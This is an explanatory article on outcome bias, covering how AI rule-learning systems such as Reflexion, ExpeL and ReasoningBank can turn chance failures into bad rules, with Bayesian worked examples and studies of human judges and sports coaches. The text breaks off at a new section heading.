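# Outcome bias when AI systems learn governing rules from results

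## How AI systems turn results into rules

Some AI systems, called rule-learning systems, review their actions and the results after a task, then write guidance to read before later tasks. These systems can show outcome bias, an error long familiar in people. Outcome bias is the habit of rating the same decision as better or worse because of a result that adds no relevant information about it. When a rule-learning system makes this error, it also records the error in its guidance.

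Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gives the example of an AI system that has to export the night's sales records using one of two tools, Ellery or Zanric. They cost the same. In the last 240 logged runs of each, Ellery succeeded 202 times and Zanric 145 times. According to the log, failures of either tool are independent one-off events. The system calls Ellery, which returns the error "upstream temporarily unavailable". Suppose the system then writes itself a rule to call Zanric first next time.

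The rule is a mistake, because calling Ellery was the right choice before the error and still is. Even with the new failure counted, Ellery has succeeded in 202 of 241 runs, or 84%, while Zanric's success rate is still 60%. Over the next hundred exports, the rule would cause about 23 extra failures, each of which someone would have to re-run by hand.

Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decision maker could know at the time, regardless of the result. The result depends both on the choice and on things that nobody controlled or could have known. Good and bad decisions can therefore both lead to good or bad results, and the log has a count for each of the four combinations.

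| | The run succeeds | The run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision (call Ellery) | Earned success: 202 | Chance failure: 38 |
| Bad decision (call Zanric for no particular reason) | Lucky success: 145 | Earned failure: 95 |

If each of these 480 runs were a separate choice by someone who knew the success rates, a reviewer who praised every choice that worked and faulted every choice that failed would misjudge 183 of them (38%). The reviewer would also praise the choice of Zanric, the worse tool, more often than fault it, because Zanric still works three times in five.

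Some failures are diagnostic results, meaning they are real evidence about the decision, the decision maker or a change in the world. If Ellery's operator had shut the service down, for instance, the error would be diagnostic, and switching to Zanric would make sense. The example rules this out because its log includes a statement that failures are one-off events. Without that statement, it would be less clear whether the error was diagnostic.

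Hindsight bias is the separate error of judging an event to have been more predictable than it was, once one knows that it happened. A reviewer with outcome bias marks down the choice of Ellery because the export failed, while one with hindsight bias believes that anybody could have seen the failure coming. Hindsight bias contributes to outcome bias, because a person who ignored an obvious warning really would have decided badly.

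### The loop from result to rule

A rule-learning system repeats a loop, and chance can affect every step. The system acts, receives a result, judges the decision, writes a lesson, stores or selects the lesson, and applies it to later tasks. A lesson is short guidance that a model writes from one or more past attempts at a task, called runs.

Chance first enters through the system's own actions. These systems rely on large language models, which produce text by drawing each next piece from a set of probabilities, so the same model can take different routes through the same task. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an agent (a language model that takes actions, here in a web browser) three times on the same 180 tasks, with no memory of earlier tasks and no change in the set-up. Its best and worst success rates differed by 4.4 percentage points.

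The result depends partly on chance events outside the AI system, such as a server being down. It may also include measurement error. Where no answer key exists, a person or program has to judge whether the run succeeded, and that judgment can be wrong.

At the judging step, the system should evaluate whether its choice was sound given the information it had. The lesson-writing systems published since 2023 mostly don't do this. They take the label "success" or "failure" and search the run for its cause. If a brief fault in a remote server caused the failure, the run contains no mistake to find, but the model may name one anyway.

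When the model writes a note, it samples from its probabilities again. After Ellery fails, it might write a narrow note (if Ellery fails and the task allows another attempt, try Zanric) or a broad one (use Zanric). Only the broad note is harmful as written, but a model can apply a narrow note too broadly. Nakayashiki prints three lessons that recommended switching tools after an error within a run. Each time, a new session of the same model followed the advice on its first choice of the next run, before anything had gone wrong.

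AI systems store the rules they write before applying them. Some keep every rule, some choose among them by a kind of vote, and some test candidate rules and keep the one that scores best. A rule tested on only a few runs can score best by luck, so testing is less safe than it sounds.

Each lesson also changes the next run, which then supplies the next lesson. When Ye and colleagues gave their agent a memory of its own lessons, the gap between the best and worst runs on those 180 tasks grew from 4.4 points to 7.8. Across two memory methods and twelve groups of tasks, the spread between runs rose in 17 of 24 comparisons and stayed level or fell in the other seven. The researchers gave the memory writer the true result of every task, so wrong labels cannot explain the increase. However, each setting had only three runs, so the estimates of spread are uncertain.

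Their finding on task order is perhaps more troubling. One of the two methods, ReasoningBank, raised the average success rate by 1.5 points when tasks came in the usual order, which happens to run roughly from easy to hard. That gain was too small to distinguish from noise. In shuffled order, which is closer to real use because users do not sort their requests by difficulty, the same method lowered the success rate by 4.5 points.

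### What the systems write, and from which runs

Researchers developed the method in 2023 and 2024. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a language model attempt a task and scored the attempt. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection on what it had done wrong and what it should have done instead, then read it before retrying the task. Over repeated trials, the agent solved 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation this way. It kept only the last one to three reflections and used them only to retry the same task, so a reflection prompted by bad luck could not last long or affect other tasks.

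*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced rules meant to hold across tasks. A model reads either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or a set of successes from different tasks, and then amends a list of general rules. Each new rule starts with a count of two. The model can later add one by voting for the rule or editing it, or subtract one by voting against it. A rule is removed when its count reaches zero. The researchers added the votes because even a successful attempt can be a poor guide.

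They also limited the work to deterministic environments, where the same actions always bring the same result. This matters because if one attempt succeeds and another fails in such an environment, something in the actions must account for the difference, and comparing the two attempts is a reasonable way to find it. But the actions were identical in two Ellery runs, one that worked and one that did not, so a model instructed to explain the difference would have to make something up.

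*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that stores step-by-step routines instead of general advice. One routine, for example, finds a place by its name on a map site, with a blank where the name would go. When the system learns as it works, a language model judges each run, and only the runs it judges successful yield a routine. A chance failure therefore cannot produce a rule against a good choice, but a lucky success can still produce a routine. Later routines build on earlier ones, as when finding a place becomes the first half of finding its zip code, so a poor routine may end up inside others.

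Later systems also learn from failures. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has the model label its own run a success or a failure and then write up to three memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. If the model labels the run a success, it is instructed to explain why the run worked; if it labels the run a failure, it is instructed to reflect on the causes and state a lesson that would prevent a repeat. The system stores every item and never removes any.

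On a set of online-shopping tasks, the model's labels matched the true result 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then simulated judges of varying accuracy and found that the agent did about equally well with any judge that was 70% to 90% accurate. This is reassuring about wrong labels but has little bearing on luck, because a failure caused by chance is still correctly labelled as a failure. Even a perfect judge would pass Ellery's error along to the step where the model is instructed to identify what went wrong.

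In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep a "playbook", a growing collection of short entries that the model draws from both successes and errors. An entry might hold a strategy, a concept or a common way to fail. They chose separate entries after seeing a model rewrite its entire memory at once, which shrank the text from 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 122 in a single step. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory. Each entry also has counters for how often the model has marked it helpful or harmful. Because the counters combine evidence from multiple runs, they should reduce the effect of one unlucky run, but each mark is still the model's own judgment of a run that chance may have affected.

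Other systems revise a whole constitution, a set of written principles that a model or group of models must follow. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses several cooperating models to add, edit and remove rules for spotting private information in documents. The system accepts a change only if it improves the score on the batch of documents that prompted the change. Because the documents come with correct answers, luck affects these scores less than it would affect results from the outside world. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), six agents in a simulated world propose amendments to their own constitution every ten turns and adopt them by majority vote. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) searches for the constitution that scores best in simulation.

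### AI advisors and the weight of a written rule

An AI advisor is a system whose stored rules shape the recommendations it gives people, for instance about a treatment, a loan or a supplier. Of the systems above, the playbook of Zhang and colleagues is the closest to an advisor, since they tested it on financial analysis and medical reasoning. Unlike those tests, the questions put to an advisor often have no answer key. The outcome comes months after someone follows a recommendation, and it is hard to tell how much of it the recommendation caused.

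When an AI system turns a mistaken judgement into a written rule, the mistake affects every similar case instead of a single recommendation. A failure that could prompt a bad rule is also likely to happen soon. At Ellery's success rate, the chance of at least one failure in any ten runs is about 82%. Once the rule is in force, the system calls Zanric every night, and because Zanric works on most nights, the rule can seem correct.

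The model that applies a rule also often doesn't see the evidence for it. ReasoningBank stores the original run beside each memory item, but only the item's title and content go into the model's instructions for the next task, so "call Zanric first" looks the same whether it is based on one run or several hundred. A person who takes advice from such a system may never see a log of the runs either. A rule's wording can also outweigh better evidence that the model does see. The models that Nakayashiki tested had the full log, yet they named the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs when they also had a lesson from a chance failure, compared with 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note.

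Written rules have an advantage over knowledge stored in a model's numerical weights because, as Thareja and colleagues point out, people can inspect, change and audit them without retraining the model. This would help with the Ellery rule only if the auditor could also see that the rule came from a single failed run.

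## What a single result can tell you about a decision

Calling a reviewer biased by a result implies a view of how much the result should have counted. It should often count for something, because bad results are usually more common after bad decisions than after good ones. A reviewer who knows little else about a decision can therefore learn something from its result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much.

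### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The rule is simplest when stated in odds. A claim with a 10% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9.

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds that the claim is true, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The formula does not include how much damage a failure did or how upsetting it was.

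Suppose there is a 10% chance that a surgeon loses 16% of patients in a certain operation, and a 90% chance that the surgeon loses the normal 8%. If a patient dies, the chance that the surgeon has the higher death rate rises to about 18%, because a death is twice as likely at that rate and the odds go from 1:9 to 2:9. If the patient lives, the likelihood ratio is 0.84/0.92, or about 0.91, and the chance falls to about 9%.

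The death is evidence that the surgeon is dangerous, but the surgeon is still much more likely to be ordinary. The estimated risk to the next patient rises only from 8.8% to 9.5%, and between seven and eight survivals would cancel the death out. A reviewer therefore has to count survivals too, although each one is weak evidence. A reviewer who counts only deaths will eventually judge every surgeon in the hospital dangerous.

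The death could simply have been bad luck, but a result can be evidence against luck even when luck remains the best explanation. Bronfman's *Rationality in Hindsight* answers this kind of objection with an example of two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Somebody picks a coin without showing which, and flips ten heads in a row. A fair coin does this once in 1,024 tries, so the flips favour the two-headed coin by 1,024 to 1. An observer who began 99.99% sure that the coin was fair should still be about 91% sure.

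The same method works for the two export tools, Ellery and Zanric. If every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before any runs (a uniform prior), the best estimate of a tool's success rate is its successes plus one, divided by its runs plus two. For Ellery, with 202 successes in 240 runs, that is 203/242, or 0.839. One more failure would lower it to 203/243, or 0.835. Zanric's estimate is 0.603. Ellery would have to fail 95 times in a row to fall below that, and long before then we would have stopped believing that its failures were independent.

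Nakayashiki built a similar margin into every task in the study. The better tool in each pair had to keep a lead of at least 10 percentage points even if it failed once more and the worse tool succeeded once more. Ellery would lead by 23 points under the same test.

A lesson written from a failure also gives no new evidence to a model that already knows about the failure, because it describes no new run. If the model lowers its opinion of Ellery after reading about the error and again after reading the lesson, it has counted one failure twice. The mistake is understandable, since the models in Nakayashiki's study knew only that their notes came from earlier runs and could have thought a lesson was based on experience missing from the log.

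### How many runs it takes to tell two options apart

If one run says so little, how many are enough? A common way to answer is to choose two error rates in advance. At 5% significance, a comparison of two equally good options will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. At 80% power, it will detect a real difference of the assumed size 80% of the time. The number of runs needed for each option is then approximately

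n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates, 1.96 is the value that corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 the value that corresponds to 80% power. For rates of 0.84 and 0.60, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3744 / 0.0576, or about 51 runs of each tool.

| Success rates | How far one failure favours the worse option | Runs needed per option |
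|---|---|---|
| 0.84 and 0.60 | 2.5 to 1 | about 51 |
| 0.92 and 0.84 (the two kinds of surgeon) | 2 to 1 | about 255 |
| 0.60 and 0.55 | 1.1 to 1 | about 1,530 |

Halving the difference between the success rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the formula divides by the square of that difference. A system that exported sales records once a night, alternating between the two tools, could tell Ellery and Zanric apart in a little over three months, but it would need more than eight years for tools that work 60% and 55% of the time.

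A wrong choice also matters less when the options are close. Picking the 55% tool over the 60% tool causes five extra failures per hundred runs, while picking Zanric over Ellery causes about 23. With no better information, a system can reasonably use whichever tool is slightly ahead, but it doesn't yet have grounds for a firm rule that one is better.

The formula assumes that the success rates stay constant, the runs are independent, and the number of runs is set in advance. A system that checks its log after every run and writes a rule as soon as one option looks better breaks the last assumption. It will find false differences more than 5% of the time, even if it applies the 5% test correctly at each check.

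### When a result is diagnostic

In terms of Bayes' rule, a result is diagnostic if its likelihood ratio differs from 1, and that ratio depends on the question. Ellery's error is very weak evidence about Ellery's success rate and no evidence about whether calling Ellery was a sound choice, because that depends on what was in the log before the call, and the reviewer can read the log.

Reviewers often know less than the decision maker did. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, use the term "actor information" for what only the decision maker knew. They discuss an earlier study in which nurses judged a colleague who had, for instance, left a bed railing down. If the patient fell, the nurses might reasonably have inferred that the patient had not been alert and that the colleague could have noticed. Baron and Hershey think it reasonable, when only the result is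 known, to start by presuming that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from a bad decision.

American judges have disagreed about this inference. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a police officer shot and killed a driver who had reached into his coat and turned out to be unarmed. The officer said the driver had moved quickly, as if reaching for a gun, but other witnesses disputed that. In 1988 a majority of the federal appeals court held that the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it. The dissenters argued that this fact could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

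*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, proposes a test that favours the dissenters. Under this test, a result is relevant to the extent that it was more likely under one side's account than the other's. Suppose half of the drivers who make such a quick movement are armed, compared with one in twenty of those who move slowly. The absence of a weapon would then favour the slow movement by 1.9 to 1, about as strongly as one death counted against the surgeon. But it would be evidence only of how the driver moved. If a video had already settled that, the absence of a weapon would add nothing about whether the officer had judged the movement reasonably.

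Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that a result can be informative even to a reviewer who has all of the decision maker's evidence, because people are often unsure what their evidence supports. In Hedden's example, someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer cannot remember which of two ways to write one step of the formula. The first version puts an exposed person's chance of getting the cancer at 99.9%, and the second puts it at 0.1%. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first version is almost certainly right.

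The argument works only where there is real doubt about how to read the evidence. There is hardly any doubt about a count of 202 successes against 145, but there may be plenty about a long medical file. Hedden also accepts that people can change their view more than the result warrants.

Results also matter when nobody knows how skilled the decision maker is. Bronfman describes two people who both claim to be experts, one of whom is an impostor. The one who keeps predicting correctly becomes more likely to be the real expert, so even the result of the first prediction on which they differ is weak evidence of who the expert is. People who use a new AI advisor are in a similar position if they cannot check its reasoning.

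Bronfman allows for odd cases in which a bad result is evidence that a decision was reasonable. Suppose the passengers of a sinking ship all have good reason to trust the life raft, so they all climb aboard, and the extra weight makes the raft slightly less likely to reach the shore. If it sinks, that is some evidence that their trust was reasonable. Similarly, an AI advisor could send so many customers to a reliable supplier that the supplier begins to miss deliveries.

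Finally, conditions may have changed since the evidence was collected. Suppose that before Ellery's error there was a 1% chance that Ellery had broken down and would fail every time until it was repaired. A working Ellery fails about 16% of the time, so one error multiplies the odds of a breakdown by 6.3.

| Failures in a row | Chance that Ellery has broken down | Chance that Ellery works next time |
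|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 83% |
| 1 | 6% | 79% |
| 2 | 29% | 60% |
| 3 | 72% | 24% |

Zanric works about 60% of the time, so the two tools are equally likely to work after two failures in a row, and the system should switch after three. Switching after one failure would make sense only if the initial chance of a breakdown was above about 6%.

The log's information about the cause of failures therefore matters. In half of Nakayashiki's 256 invented tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. In the other half, it gave only the counts. Nakayashiki treats choosing the worse tool after a failure as a clear error only in the first half, since in the second the failure might have been a sign of a current fault. That seems fair, although it may be generous to the models. Every task described both tools as operational that day and the log as stable for months,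 which is hard to reconcile with a 6% chance of a breakdown for a pair like Ellery and Zanric.

A dated log would give better evidence than a general statement. If Ellery's past failures came in streaks, a new one should raise suspicion of a fault, but if Ellery failed no more often after a failure than after a success, one more failure should change very little.

### Hershey and Baron's defence of judging by results

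Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when judging a decision by its result is justified. Lipshitz's reply, also titled *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), summarises their criticism that research on the practice had failed to show that it is a bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) had argued for that view when discussing a study in which managers counted good results among their criteria for evaluating other managers' decisions. They considered this perfectly reasonable where the decision maker knew things that the judge did not. To demonstrate a bias, they argued, an experimenter has to give the judge all the relevant information that the decision maker had, and then show that the result still changes the rating.

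Lipshitz objected that the criticism rests on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The argument is that bad decisions usually have bad results, this result was bad, and so the decision was probably bad.

Suppose a reviewer learns that an export failed but not which of the two tools the system had called. If systems call the two tools equally often, the chance that this one called Zanric is 71%, because Zanric accounts for 95 of the 133 failures in the log. If only one system in twenty calls Zanric, the chance is about 12%, so Lipshitz is right that a bad result does not show that a decision was probably bad. But in both cases the failure raised the chance that the system had called Zanric, from 50% to 71% and from 5% to about 12%. That is enough to defend Hershey and Baron's position, which requires only that a reaction to results can be reasonable.

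Their defence applies less to rule-learning systems than to people. A manager judging another manager usually lacks some of the facts, while a system reviewing its own run normally has the full record, including what it knew when it chose. If the record shows that the system read the log and called Ellery, the failure reveals no hidden information. The system could still cite the possibility of a breakdown or doubt about how to read the evidence, but it would need some reason to think that either applied.

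In an experiment in *Understanding outcome bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), luck biased some participants' judgements of others even though they could observe the others' effort perfectly, so hidden information does not fully explain the bias. *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) examines coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. The difference between a narrow win and a narrow loss is weak evidence of how well any one player performed, but coaches lowered their ratings sharply after narrow losses, and player turnover tripled.

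People can also react too little. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, studied how people judge an auditor after learning of a bad outcome. They used each person's prior beliefs to calculate how far Bayes' rule would move that person's opinion, then compared this with how far it actually moved. People were too harsh when the calculated chance of negligence was fairly low and too lenient when it was fairly high.

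*Judging Auditor Negligence* (Grenier, Peecher and Piercey, 2007) puts the turning point at about 40%. It found that most of the remedies in earlier research, which work by making people rely less on results, reduced the excess harshness below that point but worsened the leniency above it. A reviewer who ignored all results would have the same problem. *The outcome effect* (Mertins, Salbador and Long, 2013), a review of the accounting research, calls for work on how evaluators can keep the relevant information in a result without misusing the rest.

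### Blame and compensation

Rating a decision is separate from deciding who should pay for the result or be punished for it. If a one-off error in Ellery delays a customer's order, the company may owe the customer a refund even though nobody chose badly. Baron and Hershey also accept that it generally makes sense to punish people more severely when the consequences are worse. It is usually hard to find out what someone knew, so the severity of the harm serves as a clue to negligence. Punishing by severity as a general rule might also set a clearer precedent for others.

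Whether results can change how much blame a person deserves is a harder question. Philosophers call it the problem of moral luck, after two 1976 papers with that title by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. Nagel describes equally careless drivers, only one of whom happens to meet a child in the road. Most people blame that driver more, yet they also believe that nobody deserves blame for things outside their control. Nagel did not think this conflict had an easy solution. Williams describes a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and feels a kind of regret that a bystander would not. Someone who thinks Nagel's unlucky driver deserves more blame can still agree that the careless drivers made equally bad decisions. The rule for future drivers should be the same whichever driver's case prompted it.

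## Experiments on judging decisions by their results

In their 1988 paper, Baron and Hershey tested undergraduates for outcome bias in five experiments. They told the students the probability of each result and said that the decision maker had known nothing more, so that hidden information would not affect the ratings.

### Baron and Hershey's five experiments

In Experiment 1, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions. In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

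Participants gave the physician an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the gap averaged 0.70 points. It was widest when a physician had chosen between two equally good diagnostic tests, and there was no gap in one pair about a useless test for a foot infection.

Every student rated both versions of each case, which appeared far apart in the questionnaire. Many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, which helps explain why the two ratings were equal in 46% of the pairs. Students rated the success higher in 44% and the failure higher in 9%.

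The gap remained in four surgery cases where the patient made the decision, though it was smaller than in the matching physician cases (0.48 points against 0.80). In the physician cases, some students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the questionnaire revealed.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the results should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure. As a group, the seven had still rated successes higher than failures. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

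Experiment 2 tested a possible explanation, that a result draws attention to some reasons and away from others. After a patient dies in surgery, for instance, the 8% risk may seem like a stronger objection. The researchers gave 41 students a wider scale, from −30 to 30, and asked them to rate each choice and the importance of the reasons for and against it.

The students again rated decisions higher when they turned out well. After a success they also gave more weight to the reasons in favour, but only when a physician had decided on surgery. When the patient had decided, or when the case concerned a diagnostic test, they still rated successful decisions higher, but the weight they gave the reasons did not clearly change. Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference.

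Something other than results also distorted the ratings in the test cases. A woman had a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it at once only if the chance reached 20%. A positive X-ray would have raised it to only 17%, so the X-ray could not affect the treatment. The students still rated ordering the X-ray far above skipping it, whatever the outcome. They also rated the physician who skipped it −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer.

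Experiment 3 used decisions about money instead of medical ones, because real medical decisions are rarely as simple as those in the questionnaire and students might not have believed they had all the facts. Forty students rated 16 choices between gambles, with a fair roulette wheel determining every result. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

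They also judged him by results that never happened. If he took the $200, they rated his decision at 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won, even though he received the same $200 in both cases.

People sometimes call a decision bad when they mean only that it turned out badly, so some students in the earlier experiments may have been rating the outcome instead of the decision. To address this, Experiment 4 had 29 students also predict each physician's future competence, from 0 for the least competent in the United States to 100 for the most competent, as if patients would use the predictions to choose a physician. The students were told that hospital staff carried out the procedures, so a death could not reflect on the physician's surgical skill.

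Afterwards the researchers asked the students whether results should count, and they left out the ratings of anyone who said yes. The remaining students still rated both the decision and the physician higher after a success. A few of those who thought results should count treated luck as a personal trait when they explained why. One wrote that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

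Baron and Hershey did not report standardised effect sizes, so those in the table below are calculated from their test statistics. Each effect size, d, is the average gap between good and bad results divided by the standard deviation of that gap across students. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Experiment | What the students rated | Average gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|
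| 1 | Medical decisions (scale −3 to 3) | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Surgery, physician's choice (scale −30 to 30) | 4.97 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Surgery, patient's choice | 4.15 | 0.35 |
| 2 | Diagnostic testing | 3.50 | 0.59 |
| 3 | Gambles taken (scale −30 to 30) | 9.91 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Gambles declined | 5.03 | 0.66 |
| 4 | Medical decisions (scale −30 to 30) | 2.90 | 0.39 |
| 4 | Physician's future competence (scale 0 to 100) | 3.41 | 0.45 |

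In these four experiments, each student saw the same decision with both a good and a bad result, which could have led them to think the result was supposed to matter. In Experiment 5, each of 111 students saw only one version. They were taking Baron's course on thinking and decision making, so they had more reason than most people to know that a decision shouldn't be judged by its result.

Participants imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card would win each of them $20, and a black card nothing. One deck had 26 red cards and 26 black, while the proportion in the other "mystery" deck was unknown. The other student drew once from each deck and either won both times or lost both times. Participants then said whether they would let this person make two more choices for them, at various prices. Baron and Hershey compared these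 answers with those the participants had given before they knew anything about the other student's choices.

After two wins, 18 of 56 participants had become more willing to hand over the decision and one had become less willing. After two losses, five of 55 had become more willing and 20 less willing.

The design also gave participants a basis for judging the choices. Drawing a red card from the mystery deck means it probably holds more red cards than expected, which is a reason to stay with it, while drawing a black card is a reason to switch. Because the other student always switched, the one who started with the mystery deck and lost had made a better decision than the one who won. But participants trusted the winner more (13 became more willing and one less willing) and the loser less (three became more willing and 12 less willing).

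### The 2023 replication

The original experiments were small. Experiment 1, for example, had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of that experiment with 692 adults recruited online. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. They used only the bypass operation, which had an 8% death rate. Each person read one of four versions, which varied whether the physician or the patient made the decision and whether the operation succeeded or failed.

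| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | d in 2023 | d in 1988, same case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

Even after a failure, participants on average rated the decision slightly more right than wrong. Their ratings varied much more after a failure than after a success.

The change of design probably accounts for much of the increase in d. Someone who has rated the operation with one result can repeat that rating for the other version, but a person who sees only one version has no earlier rating to match. The newer design is also closer to ordinary life, and to a rule-learning system that reviews a single run. If seeing both results makes people more consistent, side-by-side evaluation might partly reduce outcome bias.

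Other changes may have contributed. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer four questions correctly, including whether the operation had succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues accept that this could have drawn attention to the result or suggested that the researchers wanted participants to use it. They also warn against comparing effect sizes from the two designs too closely. But the raw gaps, which do not depend on how d is calculated, also grew. On the same seven-point scale, the gap rose from 0.90 to 1.36 points for the physician and from 0.25 to 0.86 for the patient.

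Part of the gap in ratings of the physician may have nothing to do with luck. When participants explained their ratings, 48 people raised ethical concerns, and 45 of them had read a version in which the physician decided. Many thought the choice belonged to the patient. Such objections came up more often after a failure (29 people) than after a success (16), so the failure may have prompted people to notice a problem that was equally present when the outcome was good.

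Only 44 participants said that results definitely or probably should not count, and they still showed the bias (d = 0.64). Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. This supports the 1988 finding that people who reject the use of results still use them.

More than 90% of participants in the replication did not reject the idea that results should count. In all four groups, the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that results definitely should count, whereas seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked in Experiment 1 had said that results should not count. Most people in the replication were therefore not breaking a rule they accepted. They may have had a different idea of what makes a decision good, but they answered this question after rating the decisions and could have been justifying their ratings.

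Aiyer and colleagues added questions about responsibility and norms. People held the decision maker more responsible for a cure (an average of 6.01 out of 7) than for a death (5.51), though one might expect the reverse. After reading that the operation succeeded, they were also somewhat more likely to think that most people would have chosen it (4.04 out of 5, against 3.78 after a failure).

In an exploratory analysis, these beliefs about what most people would do accounted for about 15% of the outcome bias, while the researchers detected no contribution from responsibility. This is weak evidence that the beliefs caused the bias, because people answered the question about norms after rating the decision, so the rating could have shaped the belief.

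Neither study included a group that learned no result. It is therefore unclear whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

### Coaches after narrow wins and losses

The economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price studied professional coaches in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), using data from the National Basketball Association (NBA). Unlike students and online volunteers judging an imaginary physician, coaches can lose games and their jobs by misjudging a decision. They also know what the decision maker knew, because they are judging their own decisions.

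The researchers compared teams that had just won by a point or so with teams that had just lost by as little. A team that wins by 20 points is probably better than one that loses by 20, and its coach has good reason to keep the same players. But a single shot can decide whether a team wins or loses by one point. Narrow winners and narrow losers had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after, as Price explains in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. So if coaches were responding only to information about their team, they should be about as likely to change the starting line-up after a one-point win as after a one-point loss.

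In data from more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Brigham Young University's *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, a summary of the same study, reports a larger difference, with coaches changing the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. The summary may define "narrow" more broadly. It also reports an estimate from the economists' model that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

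Free throws provided a more direct test of luck. These are unopposed shots that a player takes after certain fouls, and a coach has practically no influence over how many the other team makes. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is small, but it would not exist if coaches learned only from relevant evidence. Betting odds did not predict which team would be luckier at free throws, so the coaches were probably not reacting to something predictable.

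An earlier version of the research, Lefgren, Platt and Price's working paper of the same title (2011), dealt with American football and sets out a model of the bias. A coach starts with some odds that the current game plan is the right one. A reasonable coach would update those odds with Bayes' rule, using the final score. A biased coach does this too, but then counts the win or loss again as if it were separate evidence. Leaving aside the possibility that the best plan changes from week to week, the model is

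odds after the game = odds before × likelihood ratio of the score × k after a win, or ÷ k after a loss

where k is 1 for an unbiased coach and larger for a biased one. Suppose a coach is 60% sure of the plan, the game is so close that the score says almost nothing, and k is 2. A win raises the coach's confidence to 75%. A loss lowers it to 43%, and the coach switches plans. A coach who was 80% sure beforehand would still be 67% sure after the loss and would keep the plan, despite having exactly the same bias.

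The economists tested the model on 5,661 games over 25 seasons, measuring a team's strategy by the share of plays on which it tried to pass the ball. In games decided by six points or fewer, the winner was only 1.8 percentage points more likely than the loser to win its next game, a difference that could easily be chance. Winning or losing had a much clearer effect on strategy. A team that had passed ten percentage points more than average in one of these close games passed about 1.5 points more than average the following week if it had lost, and 2.5 points more if it had won.

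As the model also predicts, in the second half of the season, teams that had won all their earlier games kept about as much of their strategy after a loss as after a win. Teams that had lost all their earlier games kept about as much as those strong teams after a win, but practically none after a loss. By the same logic, a rule-learning system with this bias would be most likely to abandon a sound choice when little earlier evidence supported that choice.

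Coaches reacted to expected losses about as much as to surprising ones, although they should learn little from a loss that everyone predicted. They also revised their attacking strategy when the defence was at fault.

Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same pattern again in the NBA, and also in the top women's professional league, college basketball and professional American football. They report that it has weakened over time in some cases.

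Lefgren and colleagues describe an experiment that is closer to the choice between Ellery and Zanric. Ratner and Herbst (2005) had students choose between two investments, one of which had a clearly higher expected return. Most chose it. When they chose again, 23% of those who had received a bad return switched to the worse investment, compared with 2% of those who had received a good return.

### Rewards and dismissals that depend on luck

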